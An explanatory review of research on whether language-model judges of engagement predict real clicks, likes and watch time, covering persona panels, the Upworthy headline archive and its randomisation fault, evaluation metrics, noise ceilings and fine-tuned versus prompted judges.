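# Whether language-model judges of engagement predict real human audience behaviour

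## What an engagement judge is and what it is meant to predict

An engagement judge is a language model prompted to predict how an audience would respond to a text, such as a headline, post, advertisement or video title. Its output serves as an engagement score. Finding out which of two headlines people click more means showing both to real readers and waiting for the results, whereas a model can produce a score in seconds for very little money. Publishers can use such a judge to choose what to run, and researchers can use it in place of a real audience when they train other models to write popular text.

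The simplest engagement judge is an asked model, which predicts from a prompt without any training on audience records. The alternative is a behaviour-trained model, which developers fine-tune (train further) on records of what audiences clicked, liked or watched. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared the two kinds on the same headlines. To tell whether either kind works, we first need to know what its score is meant to predict.

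### One judgement, step by step

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to write posts that win likes, and checked whether the posts became less honest during training. Their judge is a good example of an engagement judge.

In El and Zou's setup, the model being trained writes two posts about a news article. Then gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives both posts and a persona, which is a short description of a person for it to answer as. Its prompt describes a user who scrolls through their social media feed and sees the two posts, with an instruction to choose the one it would "like". It writes down its thoughts about the posts and then names its pick. El and Zou repeat this with 20 personas, add the post with the most picks to the training data, and discard the other.

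The paper measures progress by comparing the trained model with the same model before training on new articles and counting how often each one wins. An even split would be 50%, so the paper subtracts 50 from the trained model's win rate and calls the result the excess win rate. On social media posts the best result was +7.51, meaning that the trained model won about 57.5% of the comparisons. The abstract describes this as a 7.5% engagement boost, but it measures how often gpt-4o-mini picked the trained model's posts, above an even split. It doesn't mean 7.5% more likes, because no people reacted to the posts in this task.

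Other judges use several personas or none. A persona panel averages the answers of several personas or counts them as votes. A generic reader prompt asks how an unspecified typical reader would respond. The wording of the question also varies. In separate runs, Jung and An asked one model which headline it would click as a reader and which headline got more clicks. The answers may differ, because the first question asks the model to imitate one person and the second asks it to forecast the behaviour of a crowd.

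### What platforms count

Engagement is a loose name for various recorded actions. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten of them for every tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The ten required quite different things of a person, and included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes.

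Readers decide whether to click a link based on its headline and perhaps a picture, before seeing the article. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the item, and it is usually very low. Jung and An used a public archive of headline experiments from the American news site Upworthy, where the median headline had a click-through rate of about 1.0% and the 95th percentile was 3.1%.

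A like takes one tap, normally comes after the person has seen the item, and tends to express approval. A share passes the item on to the person's own friends or followers, so it takes some willingness to be associated with it. A comment takes effort to write, and an angry one counts as much as a delighted one. Dwell time is how long somebody stays on a post or article, and watch time is the same for a video. These two measures require the least effort, because the person only has to stay.

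So an item can do well on one measure and badly on another, and platforms have made use of this. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, announced that Facebook would look at whether people who clicked a link stayed away to read or came straight back, and at how many of those who clicked went on to like or discuss the story. Many clicks with quick returns suggested that readers found less in the article than the headline had led them to expect. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) describes Facebook's measure of reading time as a way to quantify "regret", and reports that Upworthy's business collapsed after Facebook began to demote stories that readers quickly abandoned. A judge trained or prompted to find the most clickable headline would not have helped Upworthy at that point, because it would have predicted clicks rather than whether people stayed to read.

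### What people say and what they do

A stated preference is what people say they want, while revealed behaviour is what they do, such as clicking or watching. Economists often treat this behaviour as a revealed preference, assuming that people choose what they want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) dispute that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. In their mathematical model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and every item in a feed has a separate value for each. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether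 to continue. Longer sessions would mean happier users if users had only a reflective self, but when they have both, a platform can lengthen sessions while the reflective self gets less and less out of them.

Clickbait is a common example of clicks differing from what readers say they prefer. El-Arini and Tang wrote that clickbait posts got a lot of clicks, but when Facebook surveyed people, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. The announcement gives no sample size. Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that people were still asking for clear headlines and publishers were still relying on clickbait.

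Milli and colleagues provide firmer evidence. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one. The ranking's choices scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Stated preference and revealed behaviour therefore agree a little on average but differ on some kinds of content, including politics.

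*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The participants blamed the feed for ranking by engagement when they cared about quality. The researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

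The prompt that El and Zou used has the form of a survey question put to an imaginary person, who is neither bored nor scrolling through a feed. The answers might therefore resemble stated preferences, and Jung and An think that they do. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to choose as a reader, and it leaned towards headlines with a question mark, which tended to lose in the real experiments. This suggests that the model favours what people say they prefer, but that remains an interpretation, because Jung and An did not survey any readers and showed only that the model's choices differ from clicks. A model might also have learned from writing about the media that people click on things they disapprove of. Only a comparison with behaviour can show how much this knowledge affects its answers.

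### Where the practice came from

The idea of questioning simulated people in bulk comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced a method they named silicon sampling. They took real participants in American surveys, described each one's party, race, gender, age and other background details in a few first-person sentences, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continue the text as that person.

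Its logic is easiest to see in symbols. Let B be a person's background and V their vote. A language model has absorbed some association between the two, P(V | B), but the mix of backgrounds in its training text is not the mix in the electorate. So the researcher takes the backgrounds from a proper national survey and lets the model supply only the votes:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summing over the backgrounds B in the survey.

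This repairs the mix of people. It does nothing for P(V | B), which has to be right already.

Argyle and colleagues tested this in three studies. In one, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and human raters judged 61.2% of the model's lists and 61.7% of the human lists to be written by people. In another, GPT-3 predicted votes in three presidential elections. For 2012, it gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 0.391, compared with a share of 0.404 among the survey's respondents. The third study gave the model a person's answers to eleven survey questions, had it produce the twelfth, and compared how strongly the answers were associated with each other in the real and simulated data. The match was close in all three studies, but the human data were all survey answers, including the votes, which people reported to an interviewer. The backgrounds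 given to the model also included party and ideology, which predict a vote much better than they predict whether somebody will watch a video to the end.

Marketing researchers then applied the method to products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a system from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that turns a model's free-text reactions into ratings of purchase intent. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, it reproduced the human rankings roughly 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. That is impressive, but purchase intent is self-reported rather than observed behaviour.

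The match on surveys is also incomplete. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones. Predicting individuals' answers is harder than matching a population's. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

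An engagement judge with personas works like silicon sampling, except that it is meant to predict people's actions instead of their answers. It may also skip the step of matching the personas to a real population. One of El and Zou's sample personas is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They repeated their experiments with demographic profiles, but drew age, sex, education, income and place of residence uniformly at random, so the distribution of profiles, P(B), doesn't describe the users of any actual platform.

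### Five meanings of "predict"

Suppose someone reports that a judge predicts engagement. They could mean any of the following:

- It picks the right winner among the versions on offer.
- It puts all the versions in the right order.
- It gets the treatment effect right, that is, the average change in the outcome from showing one version instead of another.
- Its simulated people differ among themselves as much as real people do.
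- It gets the differences between groups right, for example between younger and older viewers.

An invented case shows how far apart these are. A publisher has a one-minute video with three possible openings. It shows each opening to 1,000 randomly chosen viewers under 35 and 1,000 aged 35 or over, and records how many seconds they watch. A panel of 20 personas, ten from each age group, estimates the same thing. The averages, in seconds, come out like this:

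| Opening | Viewers under 35 | Viewers 35 and over | All viewers | Persona panel (same in both age groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 34 | 27 | 45 |
| B | 28 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 14 | 16 | 15 | 36 |

The panel correctly picks A as the winner. If the publisher only wanted to know which opening to use for everybody, the judge's answer is sufficient.

However, the panel ranks C ahead of B, so if the lawyers object to A, the publisher will fall back on the opening that does worst with real viewers. The panel also overstates A's lead over B, putting it at 15 seconds when it is 2 among real viewers, which matters if A costs more to make.

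Suppose that, of the real viewers who saw A, 60% left after five seconds and 40% watched the whole minute. That gives the average of 27 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 27. The personas all answered between 42 and 48 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. They all resemble a moderately interested viewer, but no real viewer left partway through after the first five seconds. Ku and colleagues measure this difference in spread with a variance ratio, which is the simulated standard deviation divided by the real one. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, and here it is about 0.07.

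Younger viewers watched B for 8 seconds longer than A, and older viewers watched A for 12 seconds longer than B, but the panel predicted that both groups would prefer A equally. Choosing A over B gained the publisher an average of 2 seconds per viewer. Showing each group its favourite would have added another 4 seconds, bringing the average to 31.

A judge that correctly predicts how much better or worse each version will do than the others also gets their order right, and therefore the winner. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example shows. Spread is a separate matter, since a panel's ratings could vary as much as real viewers' do and still favour the wrong opening.

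The same separations appear in real evaluations. A common measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the item that had the better observed outcome. (The invented panel gets two pairs out of three right.) One of Jung and An's test pairs is two headlines for the same article, with click-through rates of 1.20% and 0.27%. A judge that scores the better headline slightly higher gets the same credit as one that predicts a hundredfold difference. On spread, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a model that correctly described a 70/30 split but gave the same single answer in all 200 separate calls. A good overall match can also hide a very poor match within a group. In Argyle and colleagues' data for 2020, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.94 in the whole sample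 and 0.02 among independents.

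## Choosing the record of real behaviour and the measure of agreement

To validate an engagement judge, a researcher chooses a record of real behaviour, a set of items from that record, and a measure of how well the judge's scores agree with the record. These choices can change the reported accuracy of the same judge by ten percentage points or more.

### Headline experiments at Upworthy

Jung and An took their headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, which other groups also use to test engagement judges. The archive's main strength is that its data come from randomised experiments.

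Upworthy's editors wrote several "packages" for each article, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short text. To test them, the site's software picked one at random when a visitor opened a page, displayed it as a link, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) provides the totals for every test between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. It covers 32,487 tests and 150,817 packages, which were shown about 538 million times and clicked about 8.2 million times.

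Each visitor got a package at random, so the visitors who got one headline were on average like those who got another. If two packages also had the same image and text, only the headline or chance can explain a difference in clicks. The archive doesn't include the images, but it has a code for each one, so researchers can pick out the packages that shared an image, as Jung and An did. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, grouped packages by headline alone, so a difference in clicks attributed to a headline in that study may be due to the image.

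Click rates can only be compared between packages in the same test. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that the audience could change a lot from one test to the next. If a story about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's admirers could make up most of the participants for a day. Some pages also had the package at the very bottom, where many visitors never saw it. This placement lowers the click rates of all the packages in a test without favouring any of them, but makes the rates themselves hard to interpret.

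The judge's prompt can also describe the wrong situation. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, asked gpt-4o-mini how often a Facebook user would click a headline in the news feed, but the clicks in the archive came from people who were already on Upworthy's site.

All the tests come from one English-language publisher, and the last ran more than a decade ago. The editors tested only packages they expected to do well, so the archive contains few deliberately dull headlines. A judge that does well on it can tell one Upworthy headline from another, but this doesn't show that it can do the same for a bank's advertisements or TikTok posts.

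### The randomisation fault

In 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues published a correction to their paper. In tests run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the differences in impressions between packages in the same test were sometimes larger than random assignment would produce. The problem may affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive.

Matias (2024) describes the most likely cause. To cope with bursts of visitors, Upworthy used a cache, which stores a copy of a page so that the website doesn't have to rebuild it for each visitor. The website probably kept randomising, but the cache stored a page with one package and served it to everyone until the copy expired. Morning visitors might then see one headline and later visitors another, so a difference in clicks could come from the time of day instead of the headline. This remains a hypothesis because the cache's settings from that time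 are unavailable. However, the imbalance varied with the hour at which a test started, as we would expect from a cache fault.

The archive's creators advise researchers to exclude these tests from any causal analysis and have added a column that flags them. Jung and An excluded them, as did Persson and colleagues. Maiorano's main analysis covers 190 tests, 42 of them from the faulty period. Without those 42, the difference in rank correlation between a persona panel and a generic reader was no longer clear for one of the two models.

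Earlier research on the archive held up better. Matias reports that seven teams reran their published analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Two of those analyses pooled more than 20,000 comparisons each, so removing doubtful tests is much less likely to change their results than those of a validation on 190 tests.

### Logs from platforms

The archive records only clicks as an outcome. Testing a judge on likes, votes or watch time requires other data, usually platform logs, where nobody randomised who saw what. Jung and An used the first three datasets in this table, and Maiorano used MIND and the Reddit reposts.

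| Dataset | Behaviour | How items reached people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Clicks on news at MSN | A recommender chose them | The title that a user clicked against up to four that the user skipped |
| KuaiRand | Watch time on short videos | The platform inserted the test videos at random | A video that a user watched for long against one that the same user didn't |
| MicroLens | Likes per view on short videos | A recommender chose them | Videos in the top quarter for likes per view against the bottom quarter |
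| Reddit reposts | Upvotes as a share of all votes | Users posted when they liked | Different titles for the same image in the same subreddit |

(For MIND, Maiorano compared different articles in the same news subcategory by their overall click rates.)

A recommender is designed to show people what they are likely to enjoy, which distorts the record of their behaviour. Suppose it shows a football clip only to football fans and a cooking clip to everybody. The football clip may collect more likes per view even if the average viewer would prefer the cooking clip. If agreement is measured by likes per view, a judge that correctly picks the average viewer's favourite would then be marked wrong.

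Creators cause a similar problem. If a famous singer writes titles in lower case, lower-case titles will go with high like counts in the log, even though changing someone else's title to lower case would not get it more likes. Other features of the video, such as its length, matter too. Using length alone, Jung and An could tell the top quarter of MicroLens videos from the bottom quarter 68.6% of the time. A judge's score on this dataset may therefore depend much more on video length than on the appeal of the title.

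Behaviour-trained models are especially prone to this because they learn whatever regularities their training records contain. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) argues that companies can train language models on records they already hold instead of running costly experiments, as long as they are careful about causality. Otherwise, the model may learn confounded correlations, where something other than the text, such as the singer's fame, affects the outcome and is correlated with the text. If the researcher then tests the model on more records from the same log, the same correlations will be present and will raise its score.

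KuaiRand avoids part of the problem because Jung and An drew their test pairs from the randomly inserted videos and matched them for user, day and length. However, the viewing histories given to some of the judges still came from the recommended feed. Reddit reposts hold the image constant, but the time of posting differs, and votes don't show how many people saw a post. Jung and An treat their results outside Upworthy as checks on whether the pattern they found in headlines recurs elsewhere, which seems the right weight to give them.

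### Five measures on four headlines

Suppose that a test has four headlines, and that the judge gives three of them the same score:

| Headline | Observed click rate | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.4 |

Four headlines make six pairs. The judge correctly puts headline 4 below each of the others, and ties the remaining three pairs.

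**Pair accuracy** is 3/6, or 50%, if ties count as errors. If a tie earns half a point, it is 75%. This rule can matter enormously. In one of the runs by Jung and An, a small open model called Qwen3-8B chose between two headlines as a reader and then chose again with their order swapped. It picked the same headline both times in only 26.7% of pairs. Its accuracy was 51.8% with half a point for each inconsistent answer, and 15.1% with none. (Companies that check a judge against their own past experiments often report how often it gets the direction of the effect right. With two versions, that is pair accuracy under another name.)

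**The top-1 rate** is the share of tests in which the headline the judge ranked first had the highest observed click rate. Here three headlines tie for first and one of them had the highest click rate, so Maiorano would award a third of a point. Guessing would score a quarter of a point on average.

**Captured lift** measures how far the judge's choice gets from the worst headline towards the best:

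captured lift = (rate of the chosen headline − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

When favourites tie, we use their average rate in the formula. Here that rate is 1.3%, so the captured lift is (1.3 − 0.6) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 0.70. This is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing at random would give 0.525 on average.

**Goodman and Kruskal's gamma** and **Kendall's tau-b** compare the whole order. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the clicks, and D the number it puts in the opposite order. Let T₁ be the number of pairs that tie only in the judge's scores, and T₂ the number that tie only in click rates. Then:

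γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

Both run from −1 to 1. In the example, C = 3, D = 0, T₁ = 3 and T₂ = 0, so γ = 3/3 = 1, while τ_b = 3/√(6 × 3) ≈ 0.71. Gamma leaves out ties, so this judge gets a perfect score even though it rates the best and third-best headlines the same. Tau-b is lower because it penalises the judge's ties.

If a judge gives every headline in a test the same score, both formulas divide by zero, and a researcher averaging over many tests has to leave that test out. In Maiorano's study, tau-b was undefined in 51 of 188 tests when Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered as a generic reader. The model's average tau-b therefore excludes the tests where it did not distinguish between the headlines, whereas its top-1 rate covers all 188.

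The best measure depends on the use. El and Zou's judge picks the better of two posts, so pair accuracy suits it. A publisher choosing one headline out of five should use the top-1 rate, or captured lift if the second-best headline would do nearly as well. None of the five measures depends on the size of the gaps between the judge's scores.

### The noise ceiling

An observed click rate is only an estimate, and sometimes the worse headline wins by luck. Suppose that headline X has a true click rate of 1.0% and headline Y has 1.2%, and that each gets 3,000 impressions. (The tests that Persson and colleagues used had a median of 3,178 per headline.) We would expect 30 clicks for X and 36 for Y, but chance easily moves either number by five or six. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

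√(0.010 × 0.990 / 3,000 + 0.012 × 0.988 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points

The true difference is 0.20 points, or about 0.74 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, Y leads about 77% of the time, counting an exact tie as half. In the other 23%, X leads, and a judge that correctly prefers Y is marked wrong. Even a perfect judge would therefore score about 77% on tests like this one, a limit called the noise ceiling.

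The ceiling depends on the size of the true difference. It would be about 65% if Y's true rate were 1.1%, and about 96% if that rate were 1.5%. More impressions also raise the ceiling, but slowly. With true rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, each headline would need about 14,700 impressions for the ceiling to reach 95%.

Noise also makes good judges look mediocre. Suppose a judge picks the truly better headline 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the noise in the test. Its measured accuracy would be 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23, or about 66%. That should be compared with 77% for a perfect judge and 50% for guessing, rather than with 100%. Nobody knows the true click rates in real data, so a validator has to estimate the perfect judge's accuracy, for instance by fitting a distribution of true click rates to the observed clicks and simulating the tests many times.

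### Keeping only the clear winners

Another way to deal with noise is to test the judge only on pairs that differ clearly. Jung and An took the pair of headlines with the smallest p-value from each experiment and kept it if the p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two headlines were equally good. Of the 4,305 experiments in their test period, 2,892 (67%) had a pair that met this threshold.

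A test of headlines X and Y passes such a filter only if the observed gap is at least about 0.53 points. Y leads by that much in about 11% of tests and X in about 0.3%, so Y is ahead in roughly 97% of the tests that pass. The filter raises the ceiling from 77% to 97%, but it discards nearly nine tests in ten. The remaining gaps are also misleading, because they are all more than two and a half times the true difference of 0.20 points.

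In real data the filter also tends to keep pairs that really are further apart, and these are easier to judge. Jung and An divided their clear pairs into thirds by the size of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model they used as a judge, got 67.3% right in the third with the smallest gaps and 77.5% in the third with the largest.

Maiorano applied a much stricter condition: the winner had to beat every other headline in its test after a correction for the number of comparisons. A test with four headlines has six pairs, so each p-value had to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. Only 190 of 1,695 tests passed. But the p-values may be unreliable, because Upworthy's editors watched the running totals and stopped a test when they were satisfied. If they stopped while one headline was ahead by chance, the result reflected that chance lead. As Maiorano acknowledges, a stricter threshold doesn't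 fix this.

Selecting clear pairs is fine if the claim is about clear pairs. But a publisher with two new headlines doesn't know whether one would win clearly, and should expect the judge to be right less often than the published figure. The extra mistakes will matter little, since they mostly concern headlines that do about equally well. Jung and An also report a top-1 rate for all 4,407 sets of headlines in their test period, but they ran the commercial models only on clear pairs to save money, so there is no such figure for Opus 5.5.

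### Checking whether the model has seen the answers

A language model's training data may include the headlines. Upworthy published the winning versions on its site, and the archive has been public since 2021. If the winners appeared in the training data more often than the losers, a model could pick them because they are familiar, even if it cannot predict how readers respond.

Jung and An checked for this with 600 headlines, a winner and a loser from each of 300 tests. They gave the base version of Qwen3-8B the first half of each headline and had it write the rest. It completed only one headline exactly (0.17%), and it did not recall winners more often than losers.

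Persson and colleagues ran a similar check on gpt-4o-mini, the model that El and Zou used as their judge. They had it complete 300 headlines from the first four words and compared its endings with the real ones using token F1, which measures word overlap. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the real ending and the share of the real ending's words that the model produced. If both endings have ten words and one word matches, F1 is 0.1. The average was 0.093, and no headline scored above 0.5. Persson and colleagues cite a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for text that a model has not memorised.

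These results make it unlikely that either model can recite the archive, but they don't rule out recognition, which is easier. Most of us could pick a familiar headline out of a pair without being able to finish it from its first four words. A model might also have learned published findings about Upworthy, such as that negative words raised its click rates, and apply them to headlines it has never seen. Neither check tests for that. Jung and An also note that they did not test whether the model recalls click counts or check the commercial judges, and that fine-tuning might draw out memories that a completion test misses.

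The base version of Qwen3-8B picked the winner in only 53.7% of pairs when asked as a reader, which suggests that memorized results aren't helping it much. A judge that scores well could owe some of its score to memorization, so it is safer to test it on experiments that are unpublished or that ran after the model's training data ended. Upworthy's tests ended in 2015, so for any current model those experiments have to come from somewhere else.

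## Testing the judge on clicks

Jung and An tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of Upworthy headlines. When they asked it which headline it would click, it picked the one that had drawn more clicks in only 53.7% of pairs. After they trained it on click records, it was right in 86.5% or 87.4% of pairs, depending on the training method.

### The design of the comparison

Jung and An divided the archive by date. They trained on experiments created before 1 October 2014 and tested on later ones, much as a publisher would use past results to choose new headlines. The training period had 4,928 clearly separated pairs, and the test period had 2,892. They held back the last three months of the training period to choose settings such as the learning rate. They scored each final model on the test period only once.

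They also wrote down their measures, comparisons and rules before the runs they applied to, and logged every later change with its date. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards, but the protection is incomplete. A pilot study had already produced some test results when they wrote the rules, and they changed 11 rules after seeing how some of the other models did. The main comparison they fixed in advance was between two training methods, and they added the significance tests of trained models against asked ones later. This last weakness is minor, given how large the gap between trained and asked models turned out to be.

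The paper is a preprint, and both authors work at a company called Sigmine. They promise to release the code and the trained headline models, which would let others check the results.

### Four ways to learn from clicks

All the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Jung and An tried four objectives, each of which defines differently what the model should get right:

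- Click rates: the model reads one headline and predicts its click rate relative to the other headlines for the same article.
- Winners: the model reads two headlines and names the one with the higher click rate.
- Click shares: the model reads up to eight headlines for one article, each labelled with a letter, and its probabilities for the letters should match the headlines' relative click rates. Rates of 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.2% would give targets of 60%, 30% and 10%.
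- Click counts: the model reads one headline and scores it, and training makes the observed numbers of clicks as probable as possible.

The click-count objective works as follows. The prompt shows a headline and asks whether "this reader" would click it. The headline's score, ℓ, is the log-odds that the model answers "click" rather than "skip". The predicted click rate r is then

r = σ(α + ℓ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

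The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α stands for the appeal of the article, which all its headlines share. A headline with n impressions and c clicks adds this much to the log-likelihood:

c × log r + (n − c) × log(1 − r)

This is the binomial formula for c successes in n attempts, without a constant that training can't affect. Training adjusts the added weights to maximize the sum over all headlines. For each article, α is the value that makes the predicted clicks add up to the observed clicks.

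Without a separate α for each article, the model would partly learn which subjects are popular. Suppose that two headlines about a film star have click rates of 3.0% and 2.5%, and two about a zoning law have 0.6% and 0.5%. From the raw rates, the model would learn that headlines about film stars get more clicks, which doesn't help an editor choose a headline for an article about zoning. A separate α accounts for each article's appeal, so the model has to explain only the gap between the two headlines for the same article. On the log-odds scale, that gap is 0.19 for the film star and 0.18 for the zoning law, so the model learns nearly the same thing about wording from both experiments.

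In the order listed, the four objectives reached pair accuracies of 82.7%, 85.5%, 86.5% and 87.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the last two was −0.2 to 2.0 points, so by the rule fixed in advance, fitting counts was not better than fitting shares. This is unsurprising, because Jung and An show that the two objectives are almost the same mathematically when click rates are low and the headlines in an experiment get nearly equal numbers of impressions.

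### Trained and asked judges on the same pairs

The table gives pair accuracy on all 2,892 test pairs. Sonnet 5.5, like Opus 5.5, is a commercial model from Anthropic. The two classifiers are much simpler. One uses the words and two-word phrases in each headline, and the other uses a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning.

| Judge | Use of click records | Pair accuracy |
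|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which it would click | None | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which got more clicks | None | 57.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, asked which got more clicks | None | 62.8% |
| Word classifier | Trained on them | 69.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with ten solved pairs | In the prompt | 71.2% |
| Opus 5.5, asked once which got more clicks | None | 72.1% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Trained on them | 74.7% |
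| Qwen3-0.6B, click counts | Trained on them | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, click shares | Trained on them | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, click counts | Trained on them | 87.4% |

The trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. It stayed ahead in every month of the test period and for both small and large gaps in click rate. Training helped much more than making the trained model bigger. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters improved the click-count model by 0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. Training the 8-billion-parameter click-count model took 78 minutes on one Apple computer.

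The click-share model needs many experiments to train on. When Jung and An retrained it on a random quarter of the training data (1,884 sets of headlines), its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.8%. With half the data, it reached 84.5%. A publisher with a few hundred past experiments should therefore expect a smaller advantage over asking, and perhaps none.

All these figures come from clearly separated pairs, and only 67% of the experiments in the test period had such pairs. On all 4,407 sets of headlines, including the close contests, the click-count model, which is the best trained judge, picked the headline with the highest observed click rate 47.0% of the time, while guessing would give 25.1%. Some of its misses are due to noise in the clicks.

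### More effort from the asked models

The 72.1% accuracy may understate Opus's ability, because Jung and An gave it ten pairs per request and told it not to explain its answers. They therefore retested it on a random 600 of the test pairs, using high reasoning effort and taking the majority of five votes on each pair, with the headlines in random order for each vote. Its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 70.2% for single answers on the same pairs. With only 600 pairs, some of this gain could be luck. The higher figure still only matches the sentence-embedding classifier and is 7.3 points below the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model.

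Giving Sonnet 5.5 solved examples helped more. For each test pair, it received the ten most similar pairs from the training period with their winners marked. This raised its accuracy by about 8.5 points, to 71.2%, but the click-share model, which learned from the same period, was still 15 points ahead. Eight personas, combined with weights fitted to clicks, also fell short of that model, with 71.0% accuracy on the 600 pairs.

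The score also depends on how the researcher accesses the model. Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 60.3% on the 600 pairs through an API and 53.2% through Anthropic's command-line client, which adds its own instructions to every request. Part of the drop came from pairs that the model left unanswered. A validation of a prompted model therefore applies only to the setup tested and may not hold with a different client.

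### Why an earlier study was more pessimistic

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same archive in *LOLA* (2024; published in *Marketing Science* in 2025). They conclude in the abstract that none of the methods below can predict the best headline with high accuracy. They split 17,681 headline experiments at random and used 3,263 of them to measure how often each method picked the winner. Random guessing would have been right 33.0% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well, and GPT-4 reached 37.9%, or 40.0% with two solved examples. A linear regression on OpenAI's sentence embeddings reached 46.3%, and Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, reached 46.9% after LoRA training on click rates.

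The gap between 46.9% and 87.4% overstates how much the two studies disagree, because the first figure is a top-1 rate over all experiments and the second is pair accuracy on clear pairs. The first objective Jung and An list adapts the method that Ye and colleagues used for Llama. On the newer study's test data, it had a pair accuracy of 82.7% on clear pairs and a top-1 rate of 43.4%.

Even the two top-1 rates are hard to compare. The test set in *LOLA* had 12,039 headlines in 3,263 experiments, or 3.7 per experiment, whereas the full data had 4.4. With fewer headlines to choose from, guessing succeeds more often. From the sizes that Ye and colleagues report for all their experiments, the chance level should be about 25%, so their 33.0% points to an unusually easy test set. They noticed something similar themselves when Llama did better on the test set than on its own training data. They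 then repeated the embedding method on five other random splits, and its top-1 rate fell from 46.3% to between 39.8% and 40.9%. (The GPT-4 results come from the easy split, so they can't be set beside these lower figures.)

Ye and colleagues also gave GPT-4 solved examples with deliberately wrong answers. It scored 38.8% with two of these and 40.0% with two correct ones, a difference that was not significant. The examples apparently taught it the form of the task but little about what people click. Ye and colleagues used the same examples for every question, whereas Jung and An looked up similar pairs each time, which may be why Jung and An's examples helped more.

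Since the predictions were informative but unreliable, Ye and colleagues used them to start an experiment instead of replacing it. Their algorithm, also called LOLA, treats a prediction as if it were a number of impressions that had already taken place. If the model predicts a click rate p and the prediction counts as m impressions, the estimate after n real impressions and c real clicks is

(c + p × m) / (n + m)

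Suppose the model predicts 1.5% and m is 1,000, the value that worked best in their tests. If the headline then gets 3 clicks in 500 impressions, a rate of 0.6%, the estimate is 18/1,500, or 1.2%. If it continues at that rate and reaches 18 clicks in 3,000 impressions, the estimate falls to 33/4,000, or about 0.8%. The algorithm shows each new visitor the headline that looks best, with some allowance for headlines that have had few impressions.

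In simulations with the archive's data, LOLA and the model's predictions alone each earned 8 to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when there was little traffic. With more traffic, LOLA earned 4 to 5% more clicks than the predictions alone, because it could use real clicks to correct the model's mistakes. LOLA is a sensible way to use a judge that is right only some of the time, as long as the publisher can still show headlines to real people.

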